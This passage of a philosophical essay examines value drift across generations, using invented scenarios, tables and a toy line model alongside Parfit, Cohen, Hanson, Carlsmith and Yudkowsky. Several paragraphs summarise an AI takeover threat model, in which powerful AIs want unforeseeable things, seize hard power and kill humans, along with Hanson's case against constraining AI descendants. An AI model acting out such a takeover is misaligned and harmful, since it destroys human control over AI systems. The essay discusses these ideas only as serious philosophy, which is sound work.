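Comparing three futures helps show what A and B agree on. In the output world, our descendants run joyless factories. In the machine world, everyone spends a blissful life in an experience machine. In the mixed world, people are fairly happy, and the things they are happy about are real.

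| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealization A (contact with reality first) | Mixed world | Output world | Machine world |
| Idealization B (bliss first) | Machine world | Mixed world | Output world |

Both idealizations rank the mixed world above the output world, so our idealized values determinately favour the mixed world. This refutes the same-footing version. The no-ranking version is harder to dismiss, because only one of A and B ranks the machine world above the output world. If resisting drift could lead only to the machine world, our idealized values would give us no determinate reason to resist.

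We probably would not know in advance where resistance would lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that idealization A values the mixed world at 100, the output world at 20 and the machine world at 0, while idealization B values the machine world at 100, the mixed world at 70 and the output world at 0. Drift is certain to end in the output world, while resistance leads to the machine world with probability *p* and otherwise to the mixed world. Under A, resistance is worth 100(1 − *p*) and drift is worth 20, so A favours resistance whenever *p* is below 0.8. Under B, resistance is worth 70 + 30*p* and drift is worth 0, so B always favours resistance. Different figures would give a different threshold, but A and B can agree on what to do without agreeing about every possible result.

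This agreement depends on which idealizations belong to *V*. If an idealization that values only output is also admissible, it ranks the output world first and the agreement disappears. That is the membership version of premise 4, which needs its own test. The amount of agreement may also change as drift continues.

### The symmetry between generations

Descendant values are probably indeterminate too. The inhabitants of the output world may never have decided whether to measure output by weight or by price, or whether a large output soon is better than a larger one later. If their answers could depend on the order in which they considered these questions, they would have several admissible idealizations, as we do. In that case, if indeterminacy deprives present values of a special claim on the far future, it does the same to descendant values.

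If an agent's values are determinate, there is a fact about what the agent wants, but that does not give anyone else a reason to want the same. So it would not help a defender to answer that our descendants could be more like Clippy, the robot with a single goal written into its design, and have determinate values while ours are indeterminate. If determinacy gave values more authority, Clippy would have a better claim on the future than any human being.

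If neither generation has a special claim, the two may seem to be tied. People often respond to a tie by tossing a coin or giving each side an equal share. Someone who cites indeterminacy as a reason not to resist drift would instead let it continue, which leaves the whole future to the descendants. If the two generations have equal standing, it is unclear why standing aside should need less justification than resisting.

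### Two posts about letting values change

Two opposing posts on the forum LessWrong show how hard it is to find a neutral position. In *Value Deathism*, Nesov compares people who accept value drift to people who persuade themselves that death is good because they cannot avoid it.

One commenter objects that calling gradual drift "business as usual" is as much a value judgment as calling a changed future "not OK". Another asks whether Nesov is worse off for having come to value sex at puberty. This example is of limited help, because an adult who approves of the change already has the new desire, and brainwashed people approve of their new values too. A third commenter points out that nobody with a year to live would accept $1,000 on condition that their family be tortured a minute after they die. People care about some things they will not live to see, so telling resisters that they will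 be dead by the time values have changed does not answer them.

Gordon Seidoh Worley takes the opposite side in *Let Values Drift*, a LessWrong post from June 2019. He thinks supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, value it because conditions in their lives led them to. If those conditions change, he is willing to let their values change too. A critic replies that every value has causes, so this reasoning would leave no values worth preserving. The critic accepts that other values might have arisen instead, but says that the winner of a race does not agonize over how someone else might have won.

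Worley answers that he is not telling anyone what they ought to do. He finds opposition to drift strange and thinks attachment to present values and a fear of impermanence best explain it. But he also says he would not protect any value against drift, because he expects values that are useful in their environment to last. This makes usefulness the test, and a taste for output easily passes it in the running case. Present people can reasonably ask why they should accept that test. Worley himself rejects the view that no value is better than another, and says that holding it would mean giving up being a mind altogether. So someone can be relaxed about drift without accepting the same-footing version.

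### Acting on one's own values

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that a rational agent gives priority to the values they now accept. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. The young man could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and take care to keep a path open to eventual respectability. But if he believes his future values are worthless, Parfit thinks it would be irrational for him to give them the same weight as his present ones. Giving priority to present values is compatible with expecting to grow wiser, because if we can predict a particular change of mind and believe it will be an improvement, we have in effect already changed our minds.

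Parfit assumes that values can be better or worse justified. When A and B disagree, neither is better justified for us, so we might treat the choice between them as a lifestyle choice. But when they agree, we have a settled judgment to act on. We can predict that people who care only about output will reject that judgment, but this is no reason for us to give it up.

Parfit also considers the suspicion that it is arrogant to assume that one's own present values are the best justified. He finds the question puzzling and feels drawn in both directions. But if the suspicion is right, it supports giving equal weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right, rather than favouring a person's later values. For a whole generation, that would include its ancestors and rivals as well as its descendants, so people would gain no special authority by coming later.

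Parfit illustrates the conflict between earlier and later values with a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later begs her, and to regard any husband who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe that she is still bound to the young man she married, and that the older man cannot release her. The older man is thinking clearly but has different ideals, unlike a smoker begging for cigarettes, whose judgment is clouded by addiction.

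Suppose the young man had never decided whether the peasants should own separate plots or farm the land in common, and that reflection could have led him to either answer. His ideals would be indeterminate on that question, but that would give him no reason to leave the decision to a middle-aged man who wants to keep the estates, because keeping them is wrong according to both versions of the young man's ideals.

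Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies his principles to only one side. If the older man is a different self, who cannot release the wife from a promise she made to the younger man, then the younger man cannot bind the older one either. Yet the younger man is trying to give away the older man's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years, so it is unclear how far her promise still binds her.

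Beck's objection concerns what the young man is entitled to do. It does not show that he was wrong to want the peasants to have the land. Similarly, we may have good reason to prefer the mixed world to the output world without having the right to impose it on the people who would live there. Beck's point about the wife also raises a practical problem. If we rely on a court, a trust or a government to uphold present values, the people who run it will be subject to drift too.

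### Conviction, choice and stubbornness

If people may act on their own values, they still have to decide how far to let reflection change those values. Gloor imagines and rejects a wager in favor of deferring completely to reflection, on the grounds that nothing is at stake if reflection does not converge. Without convergence, someone with firm convictions may give up a cause worth fighting for and get only the rather arbitrary result of one procedure, which is a loss by their current standards. The wager makes more sense for people whose values are still largely unformed.

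Gloor suggests that people with firm convictions can use conservative procedures of reflection, which fill the gaps in their thinking without putting those convictions at risk. He also claims that reflection matters to a person exactly in proportion to how likely they think it is to change their mind. This seems too strong, because confident people may underestimate how much they have to learn. Carlsmith replies that even people who are very unsure of their values may prefer conservative procedures, and that this may be reasonable for everyone.

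Carlsmith also doubts that our idealized selves should have the final say. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. Even if he would become such a person under certain conditions, he still has to decide how to respond to that fact. Carlsmith therefore treats idealized selves as possible advisers and thinks that people partly create their values by choosing. He admits that he has no worked-out account of how such choices can avoid being arbitrary, but he expects them to differ from picking between two identical objects, since the person choosing is not indifferent.

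If Carlsmith is right, we can act on a value without first proving that every idealized self would share it. Present people could then settle the conflict between A and B by committing themselves to contact with reality, without showing that reflection was bound to lead them there. Such a commitment is easier for one person than for a generation, whose members may commit themselves to different things. It also gives us no authority over our descendants, who could make choices of their own.

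This may seem to justify any stubbornness. A slaveholder could say that his convictions are firm, that he chose them, and that he does not want to put them at risk.

One answer is that people have more than one value. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, a podcast conversation with Hanson, the philosopher Agnes Callard points out that we can question how we pursue one value by holding another fixed and asking whether the pursuit serves it. For example, a woman who loves buying dresses may question the habit because she also wants space in her bedroom. The slaveholder may prize liberty for himself and his neighbours, and may be unable to explain why it matters only for them. He may also believe falsehoods about the people he enslaves. In that case Gloor's defence of conviction does not apply to him, because it covers only people who are not making an easily identifiable mistake.

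These replies will not persuade everyone. Carlsmith accepts that a perfectly coherent agent could aim to maximize suffering without being mistaken by its own standards. Nobody could argue such an agent out of its aim by appealing to its other values, though other people would still have good reason to stop it.

### Attachment to what already exists

Premises 1 and 2 leave out attachment to things that exist now, which is one reason for resisting drift. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Someone who wants only to maximize value is indifferent between gaining something worth 5 units without destroying anything and gaining something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Cohen's conservative prefers the first option because the second destroys something valuable.

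The philosopher Samuel Scheffler extended this idea to future generations in lectures at Oxford in 2015. He distinguishes between believing something is valuable and valuing it oneself. You may believe many antique rugs are valuable, but if you value one that has been in your family for generations, you have reasons to look after it that you don't have for the others. This kind of valuing requires acquaintance, so you can't be attached to friends you haven't met or to novels nobody has written. Scheffler thinks our concern for the far future grows out of such attachments, because we love humanity and the activities we take part in and want them to continue.

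If Cohen and Scheffler are right, premise 1 is false as it stands, because we can have reason to resist a change that would not make the future worse. Premise 2 also matters less, because a person who is attached to music or friendship now can have a reason to preserve it without knowing whether A or B is their idealized ranking.

We still need some reflection, because people have also been attached to duelling and aristocratic privilege. Scheffler's own account of valuing includes a belief that the thing is valuable, and that belief can be mistaken. A fairly weak test may be enough, such as rejecting a thing only if every member of *V* condemns it. Music and friendship would pass this test even if the members of *V* disagreed a good deal.

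The philosopher Hilary Greaves questions whether Scheffler has found a separate source of reasons. On her reading, he mainly describes the fact that we care about future generations, and we care because their lives matter whether or not we do. Her objection is strongest for those who think that future lives matter independently of anyone's attitudes. Idealizing subjectivists reject this view, so they will find it harder to dismiss an attachment as a mere fact about our psychology.

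How long attachment can justify resisting value drift depends on why attachment gives us reasons. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points to the pain people feel when an attachment is severed. This is a good reason to avoid sudden change within a lifetime. But if values drift slowly, older people can keep their attachments until they die, while younger people form new ones. Even a complete change over ten thousand years might cause very little of this pain.

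Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with what he calls the existential and attitudinal explanations of the conservative intuition, and prefers an "object-affecting" one. If the reason to preserve a cathedral concerns the cathedral itself, that reason could outlast everyone who is now attached to the building. But preserving valuable objects is not the same as preserving values, since the inhabitants of the output world might keep every cathedral standing and use them all as warehouses. A tradition of worship, by contrast, survives only if some people continue to care about it.

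It is also unclear how much weight attachment should have against other considerations. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier paper in which Cohen declines to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. Scheffler holds that sufficiently strong reasons can outweigh our attachments, and he wants human creativity to continue in unpredictable ways, so his view gives little support to lock-in.

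Attachment also lets drift accumulate. If each generation changed one per cent of what it inherited, the rate that Aaronson suggests people can live with, less than 2 per cent would remain after ten thousand years, at four generations per century. No generation would have lost much that it was attached to. By then our descendants would be attached to their own way of life, and Cohen's bias would give them a reason to preserve the output world. Attachment is therefore a good reason to slow drift and to pass on what we value to the next few generations. It is a much weaker reason to resist drift over thousands of years, for which we need to rely mainly on what the members of *V* agree about.

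## Testing whether drifted values count as an idealization of ours

Idealizations A and B both rank the mixed world above the output world, but the membership version of premise 4 adds another admissible idealization that ranks the output world first. Defenders of this version can say that drift is one more route from our present values and that its result has the same standing as A or B.

Hanson comes closest to arguing that drifted values count as an idealization of ours. He argues that we have no good reason to hold our descendants to our values, but he does not claim that their values are idealizations of ours.

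### Hanson's case for letting descendants differ

Hanson argues in his 2023 post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that even without AI, the future "was never going to be aligned" with what we want. Human cultures are very malleable, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects technological and economic change to become more than fifty times faster within about a century. If culture keeps pace, people alive today may have to share the world with more powerful descendants whose values they find strange.

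Hanson also thinks that most people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that followed, had they understood them. In Lantz's paraphrase, we are here because our ancestors did not know how strange things would get and did not coordinate to prevent it. Hanson thinks it would be unfair to deny our descendants the same freedom, and also unwise. He compares the second mistake to people in 1960 deciding what all future computers could be like, when they could not have learned much about computers by thinking for twenty years without building any.

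In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson extends this argument to AI. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs human traits such as friendship, laughter and a love of liberty, and he expects those AIs to pass the traits on to the AIs they help build, so he regards AIs as literally our descendants. Since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, he considers hostility to AIs an evolutionary mistake, like forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed. Since nobody lives in space yet, the ban would only deprive the people of Earth of some of their own descendants.

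Hanson's September 2025 essay, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's paraphrase, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind does little to help us predict what it will want in new conditions. For example, it would have been hard to predict that evolved humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They conclude that powerful AIs will want things we cannot foresee and will kill us to get most of them. They also argue that joy is rare among possible minds, so a world of AIs would probably contain little value.

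Hanson objects that this reasoning applies to any descendants who change through training or selection. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much larger "them", we cannot predict what they will want, and they will be stronger than us. The same reasoning then implies that they will kill us and that we must prevent them from existing. Some people reply that AI might change faster than other descendants, but Hanson does not see why clock time should matter more than the pace at which the creatures experience events. Others reply that human desires are less pliable than those of AIs, but he thinks culture makes people quite pliable too. He also doubts the book's premises. Joy may be common, we may be able to infer something about later wants from past selection, and we may be able to keep influencing our successors for a long time by rewarding some of their behaviour.

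According to Garfinkel, one reason to treat AI differently from humans is that human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, and AIs need not share those biases. But even if Hanson is right that the two cases are alike, people who fear drift in AIs could respond by fearing it in humans too.

The appeal to descent does not show that drifted values are an idealization of ours either. Natural selection favours a disposition if creatures that have it become more numerous, but that is not a reason to adopt it. In Lantz, Hanson predicts that a creature loyal to its lineage will win out over one loyal to its present form. He may be right, but the producers in the output world have also won, and their winning does not show whether reflection would lead us to agree with them.

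### Carlsmith's answer

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's complaint about people who fear future AIs more than future humans. These people expect AIs to be more likely to murder and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks they are wrong on both counts, so he attributes the extra fear to arbitrary partiality towards their own group. He argues that AIs will be more like us than people expect, and that future humans will be less like us.

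Carlsmith finds the claim about AIs under-argued. Training AIs to fit into a human economy may not give them human values, and laws may not protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power. He takes the claim about future humans more seriously. If human values would drift even without AI until our descendants created a world worthless from our perspective, he says, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over it.

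Hanson notes that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not make us more Greek. But almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and Carlsmith points out that even creatures that wanted to maximize suffering would be. He thinks we should first ask whether the *Greeks* would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. If so, their example supports allowing changes that we would accept on reflection. If they would be horrified even on reflection, copying their restraint is likely to give us a future that would horrify us. Hanson seems to want to say that they would be horrified and that we should follow their example anyway.

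Indeterminacy complicates Carlsmith's question because a Greek might approve of our values after some admissible courses of reflection and not after others. He can have several admissible idealizations, so approval after one such course would be enough to make values like ours one of them. Testing only whether our values are among his idealizations is therefore less demanding than requiring that the Greeks would definitely be glad. But it still requires some way of improving the Greek's attitudes that would lead him to our values. The fact that history led from his society to ours does not show that there is one.

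Carlsmith remains uneasy about trying to control future people's values, though he rejects Hanson's description of it as brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and someone diverting it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. This does not brainwash Sally, because she never exists. Carlsmith adds that we can try to prevent a worthless future without locking in our present opinions. He worries about how much power anyone should have over who comes next, and we could share that worry even if we were certain that our descendants' values were not an idealization of ours.

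### What our ancestors would have accepted

Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people are slaves by nature because they cannot deliberate for themselves. Evidence could have counted against this claim. If he had seen former slaves and their children governing cities and writing philosophy, he would have had to explain the evidence away or give up the claim. If he had given it up, his own belief in justice would have counted against slavery, and preventing later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

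In a similar example in Lantz, Mowshowitz says that ancient people worshipped Apollo largely for practical reasons, so they would not mind giving it up once they realized it brought no benefit. Hanson replies that many attitudes to marriage, children, war and death are not practical in this way, at least in people's own minds. Showing someone that such an attitude had become useless would not necessarily change it.

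Argument was not the only cause of abolition. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says that changes in values typically end a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell everyone why they should be happy with the result. He asks how far we can trust those stories. But people who resisted a change brought about by force might still have accepted it on reflection. The membership version therefore depends on whether some admissible procedure would lead to the new values, not on how people came to hold them. The history still matters as evidence, because if people changed their minds after hearing good arguments, we have already seen such a procedure work. We would still have to find one if they changed because they lost a war.

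The spread of farming is a better example of change that people would not have accepted on reflection. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses it to illustrate an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

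If we told a forager that her descendants would come to accept hierarchy and obedience, as farmers did, we could add that farming societies have more people and win more fights. This might persuade her to take up farming for her own safety, but it would not show that obedience is admirable or that she had misunderstood anything about living as an equal.

Assadi mentions the Andaman Islands, where people kept foraging while farmers had no ships that could reach them. This suggests that competition was an important cause of the spread of farming elsewhere. But the example is weak evidence about what foragers would have chosen, because isolation also kept the islanders from learning about farming.

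The forager might feel differently if we showed her all of later history, including modern medicine and long lives. But she already wanted her children to live, so she could approve of medicine without changing her values. Hanson himself suggests in Lantz that we separate increases in power from changes in values. We can therefore agree that farming eventually led to great benefits without assuming that she would have come to share the values of farmers or modern people.

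So our ancestors would have been wrong to resist some changes and right to resist others. Aristotle would have had reason to welcome abolition, but the forager probably wouldn't have had a similar reason to welcome kings.

### Learning and getting used to things

People can also come to accept a change simply by living with it. In Lantz, Aaronson discusses a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the modern world and immediately adopts its values. Aaronson finds this implausible but thinks our world might seem ordinary to Plato after a decade. In that time Plato could hear good arguments for the equality of women, but he could also stop noticing things he had good reason to dislike. We could test whether he had learned something by asking him to explain the change to the person he was when he arrived. He should be able to point to a mistake or an overlooked fact that would have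 mattered to him then.

On another account, which Callard gives in Minds Almost Meeting, people improve their values by trying to care more fully about something they already value. Other values may come to matter less to them as a result. Aristotle, for example, might have become less attached to being a master as he came to care more fully about justice. Callard thinks we cannot doubt a value by asking whether it is true, as we can with a belief.

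Callard describes something a person tries to do, and competition could have produced the values of the producers in the running case without anyone trying to value output better. The producers therefore may not have improved their values in the way Callard describes, even though people today already care about output and the producers care about it more fully.

### Three tests of a process

We can test a process that changes values by asking whether the change would have happened regardless of its content, whether present people would endorse the process if they knew how it worked, and whether the process responds to reasons. Reflection, chance and selection give different results on these tests.

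| Process | Would the change have happened whatever its content? | Would present people endorse the process? | Does the process respond to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | No, if the person assesses the arguments carefully | Usually | Yes |
| Chance | Often | Mainly when little is at stake | No |
| Selection | No, because some values spread better than others | Only if they accept what it selects for | Only when those reasons happen to affect what spreads |

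People would probably not want chance to decide whether their descendants care about cruelty, though they may be happy for it to influence their descendants' taste in music.

Selection is harder to judge because it passes the test about content. A taste for output spreads because of what it leads people to do, and a taste for leisure would not have spread as well in the same conditions. But this shows only that selection responds to whether a value spreads, and as Assadi observes, fitness and moral desirability are different properties.

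Suppose that everyone in one population would, on full reflection, value contact with reality above everything else, and that nobody in another would value it at all. If caring about contact with reality slows production, competition will tend to eliminate that concern in both populations. Assadi mentions an extreme possibility, raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete. This could happen however much their ancestors would have wanted to preserve it.

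Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) discusses the hope that people with good values could compete as hard as anyone else and then use what they win for better things. This hope rests on the "strategy-stealing assumption". A utilitarian, for example, could copy everything a paperclip maximizer does to gain resources, and differ from it only in what they finally make. But this may not work against "locusts", Carlsmith's name for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and a utilitarian who copied this would destroy the resources they wanted to use.

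Selection can therefore change what agents want as well as which agents are in charge. Carlsmith thinks it may favour agents that value useful things for their own sake, which is how the producers came to value output. Assadi adds that if competition changes people's values, a later opportunity to stop competing and choose the future may come too late, because the people choosing will already have the changed values.

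Carlsmith also suggests that agents who do not care about value drift may have an advantage, because they do not have to put resources into preventing it. Our descendants might then conclude that drift had been harmless. Their opinion would be poor evidence, since competition could have favoured it whether or not it was correct.

A world of locusts might not be as bleak as it sounds. Carlsmith thinks consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and the world, and cooperation may remain useful. If the output world contained more of what we value, that would affect how we ranked it, but it would not make the producers' values an idealization of ours. The producers could still value these things only as means to output.

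Whether people would endorse selection depends on what it selects for. Assadi distinguishes competition that someone sets up for a purpose, as when politicians compete for votes, from competition that arises without one. In a comment on Hanson's 2025 essay, Vasco Grilo quotes Maarten Boudry's similar distinction between blind evolution and domestication. Dog breeders select for friendliness by controlling which dogs reproduce. Future generations might likewise use selection to promote values they had chosen after careful thought, and the people in charge would then guide the process in response to reasons. In the running case, nobody directs the competition.

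Hanson trusts competition more than most people do, but he also worries about recent changes in values. *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (Hanson 2024) says that rapid changes in cultural norms are "not mostly driven by reason". *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave that year, reports his view that there are now far fewer cultures and much less selection between them, so change happens within cultures. If he is right, we cannot assume that modern values have survived either careful argument or strong competition between cultures.

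### Where the line blurs

The tests may not have determinate results. When we ask whether present people would endorse a process, we could mean people as they are or people after reflection. If we mean people after reflection, we again have to choose an idealization procedure. People can also disagree about what counts as a reason. Someone who cares a lot about output might think that inefficiency is a good reason to lose interest in art. Carlsmith acknowledges that the question of which changes in values count as rational may not be entirely empirical.

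Ordinary upbringing shows how hard it can be to separate the influence of argument from that of pressure. In Lantz, Hanson says we pressure children to act as if they had our values until they do. Children also ask for reasons and sometimes get good ones. A defender of the membership version could say that our own values come from this mixture of pressure and argument, so it would be unfair to reject our descendants' values for coming from the same mixture.

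This objection does not account for the different roles that the two sets of values have in the argument. Our present values are the starting point for our idealization, and they can have that role regardless of how we acquired them, because the idealization procedure is supposed to correct their flaws. The membership version instead treats our descendants' values as the result of improving our attitudes, so its defenders need to show that something improved them. Our descendants can still use their own values as the starting point for their own reflection.

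The line between admissible and inadmissible processes may be vague, but some cases are still clear, as with baldness. Reasonable standards may differ in strictness, but a process that fails all of them is clearly inadmissible. A standard that admits any values that win out in competition would also admit values people acquire from a blow to the head, as long as the injury led them to have more children, so people who idealize in order to correct our attitudes cannot accept it.

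Mere alteration is clearest when nobody changes their mind. If farmers take over the land and the foragers die, the average person's values may change greatly, but the foragers have not learned to appreciate hierarchy. Nobody's attitudes have improved, so there is no idealization. Insight is clearest when people give up a value because they discover that it depended on a false belief, as Aristotle might have done. Many other cases are less clear, such as when people become less religious as they grow richer or reorganize their lives around a new pleasure.

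The producers' values came from competition, so their history gives us little reason to think these values are an idealization of ours. Reflection could still lead present people to the same values, but they would have to understand what output is useful for and then stop caring about all of those things for their own sake. Present people value output mainly as a means, so there is strong reason to deny that Idealization C, under which people value only output, is admissible.

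We may still have something to learn from the producers. Suppose they had studied animal minds and discovered that animals suffer much more than we realized. We might conclude from their evidence that we should stop eating meat, while still rejecting their indifference to bliss or contact with reality.

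## Working out what drift does to the agreement that remains

The mixed world, where people are fairly happy and the things they are happy about are real, is acceptable under both idealization A and idealization B. People who want to resist drift can therefore grant that our idealized values are indeterminate and still object to losing that world. This is the shared-ground reply to the equal-standing argument. Its two readings differ over whose acceptance counts.

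### Whose acceptance counts

On the first reading, we judge futures only by present idealizations, so the shared ground is the set of futures that are acceptable by the standards of every member of *V*. Drift cannot change this set, because what our descendants come to want has no effect on what we would have concluded on reflection. But drift does change the chance that the actual future will be in the set. People who care about happiness and contact with reality will aim at something like the mixed world, and they may get it. The producers aim at output, so they would create the mixed world only if it happened to be the most productive.

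On the second reading, the shared ground contains only the futures that all our admissible idealizations and all our descendants' accept, so including theirs cannot enlarge it. A future that A rejects stays excluded even if every producer approves of it, and a single rejection by one of the producers' idealizations is enough to exclude a future that A and B both accept. If the producers accept only the output world, none of the three worlds in the running case is acceptable to everyone.

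The second reading has the tactical advantage of giving our descendants the standing that the equal-standing argument claims for them while still counting drift as a loss. But it proves too much. Since any newcomer with different values can shrink the ground, the best way to protect it would be to have very few people. A commenter on Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* raises a similar difficulty about power. If we lose out whenever powerful beings with different values join the world, then ordinary population growth is bad for us. The commenter doubts that anyone would be selfishly better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of the power.

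Having less common ground between generations is therefore a problem when they have to agree on something, such as a constitution that each must be willing to keep, but it is not bad in itself. The first reading gives a more direct reason to resist drift, because losing a future that all our idealizations accept is a loss by our own standards, even if no one later minds.

### A model on a line

A simple model shows how indeterminacy and drift interact. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

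Each value system and each possible future is a point on a line. Present idealizations occupy every point from −*w* to *w*, so *w* measures how indeterminate our values are. Each idealization accepts any future within a distance *r* of itself, where *r* is 1.5. A future at distance *x* from the centre is *x* + *w* away from the furthest idealization, so every idealization accepts it if *x* is no more than *r* − *w*. At least one accepts it if the nearest does, which requires *x* to be no more than *r* + *w*.

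Our descendants' idealizations have the same spread as ours, but their centre is at distance *d* from ours, and they bring about the future at *d*. Our shared ground and theirs each have length 2(*r* − *w*). They overlap by 2(*r* − *w*) − *d* until *d* reaches 2(*r* − *w*), when the overlap falls to zero.

Suppose that values take a step of 0.5 every century, in a random direction. Because some steps cancel others, the typical distance after *n* centuries is 0.5 times the square root of *n*. (This is the root mean square, so some histories will lead further away and others will stay closer.)

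| Limit on *d* | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every present idealization accepts the future up to *r* − *w* | 1.0 (4 centuries) | 0.5 (1 century) |
| At least one present idealization accepts it up to *r* + *w* | 2.0 (16 centuries) | 2.5 (25 centuries) |
| Ground common to both generations is gone at 2(*r* − *w*) | 2.0 (16 centuries) | 1.0 (4 centuries) |

Greater indeterminacy has two opposite effects. It delays the point at which what drift has produced is unacceptable under all our idealizations, from 16 centuries to 25. Defenders of the equal-standing argument would expect this, since a wider range of idealizations is more likely to include one under which the result is acceptable. But greater indeterminacy also makes agreement easier to lose. When *w* is 1, a single typical century of drift covers the whole distance within which everyone accepts the outcome, and the two generations'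 common ground disappears four times as fast.

Between the first two limits, some present idealizations accept the future and others reject it, so our idealized values do not determinately condemn it. The equal-standing argument is most plausible in this zone, which is 2*w* wide and so grows with indeterminacy. A defender of the shared-ground reply can still point out that every idealization accepts a future at the centre, while only some accept a future in this zone. If only acceptability counts, the centre is at least as good as a future in this zone on every idealization. If rankings count too, the case for the centre is weaker, because an idealization at 0.5 ranks a future at 0.8 above one at 0.

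These times depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are random. If competition pushed values in the same direction every century, *d* would reach 2.0 after four centuries and 2.5 after five. Each step might still seem small to the people who lived through it.

If *w* is greater than *r*, there is no shared ground, because the idealizations at the two ends are more than 2*r* apart and no future is within *r* of both. The shared-ground reply then fails, since drift cannot take away agreement that never existed. The idealizations could still agree about some comparisons. If each preferred futures nearer to it over more distant ones, they would all rank a future at *w* above any future further along in the same direction. That would be a reason to resist drift, but it would rest on agreement about rankings, like the agreement between A and B that the mixed world is better than the output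 world.

### The fragility of value

The reply therefore works only if *r* is at least *w* and less than *w* + *d*. If *r* is less than *w*, no future is acceptable to everyone. If *r* is at least *w* + *d*, every present idealization accepts the future that our descendants bring about, so drift has caused no loss by the reply's standard. For example, when *w* is 0.5 and *d* is 2, *r* has to be at least 0.5 and less than 2.5.

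Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the best-known case for a small *r*. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by agents who have inherited human values in detail. One of his examples is a mind that has nearly all our values but not our dislike of repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind does not care about contact with reality, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin the future, but not that this is true of every value.

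Yudkowsky would welcome a galactic civilization whose inhabitants had pleasures he could not share, and thinks success would look like this, but he denies that it would come about by itself. He argues that humans want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve. Most minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found, so the usefulness of exploring does not mean that any successful mind would dislike repetition. The producers in the running case fit this description, since they would investigate only what might increase output.

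He also thinks such losses would be permanent, because once nobody holds a value, nobody will want to bring it back. In the model they are temporary, since a random walk on a line eventually returns to where it started, but a random walk in three or more dimensions may never return.

Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different from us. Each example removes a whole value, which may be a large change even if it takes few words to describe. So the examples show that some changes that sound small would be disastrous, but not that most small changes would be.

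A more general argument starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximize it. Carlsmith explains a version called extremal Goodhart. Two value systems may rank familiar options similarly, but an agent with enough power will search a much larger range for the best option by its own values, and in that range the two rankings may no longer be correlated. If so, we should expect an outcome that is ideal by one system to be about as good by the other as an outcome picked at random, which for most people would mean some lifeless arrangement of matter.

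Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's illustration. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by moral rules all think giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. If we follow each morality to its extreme, utilitarians fill the universe with rats on heroin, while believers spend all their time singing to God inside huge cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares the moralities to train lines that share a stretch of track and then end on opposite sides of the map. Carlsmith considers the general argument incomplete, since its defenders still have to explain when and why the correlation between similar values would break down.

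If the argument is even roughly right, *r* gets smaller as agents become more capable of pursuing their values to extremes. Descendants with ploughs and sailing ships could have quite different values from ours and still leave a world we would find tolerable, but descendants with those same values and the power to rearrange galaxies might not. Suppose *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.8 while *w* stays at 0.5. The furthest future that all our idealizations accept is then at 0.3 instead of 1.0. Once *r* falls below 0.5, no future is acceptable to all of them, even though our values are no more indeterminate than before.

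### A deeper atheism

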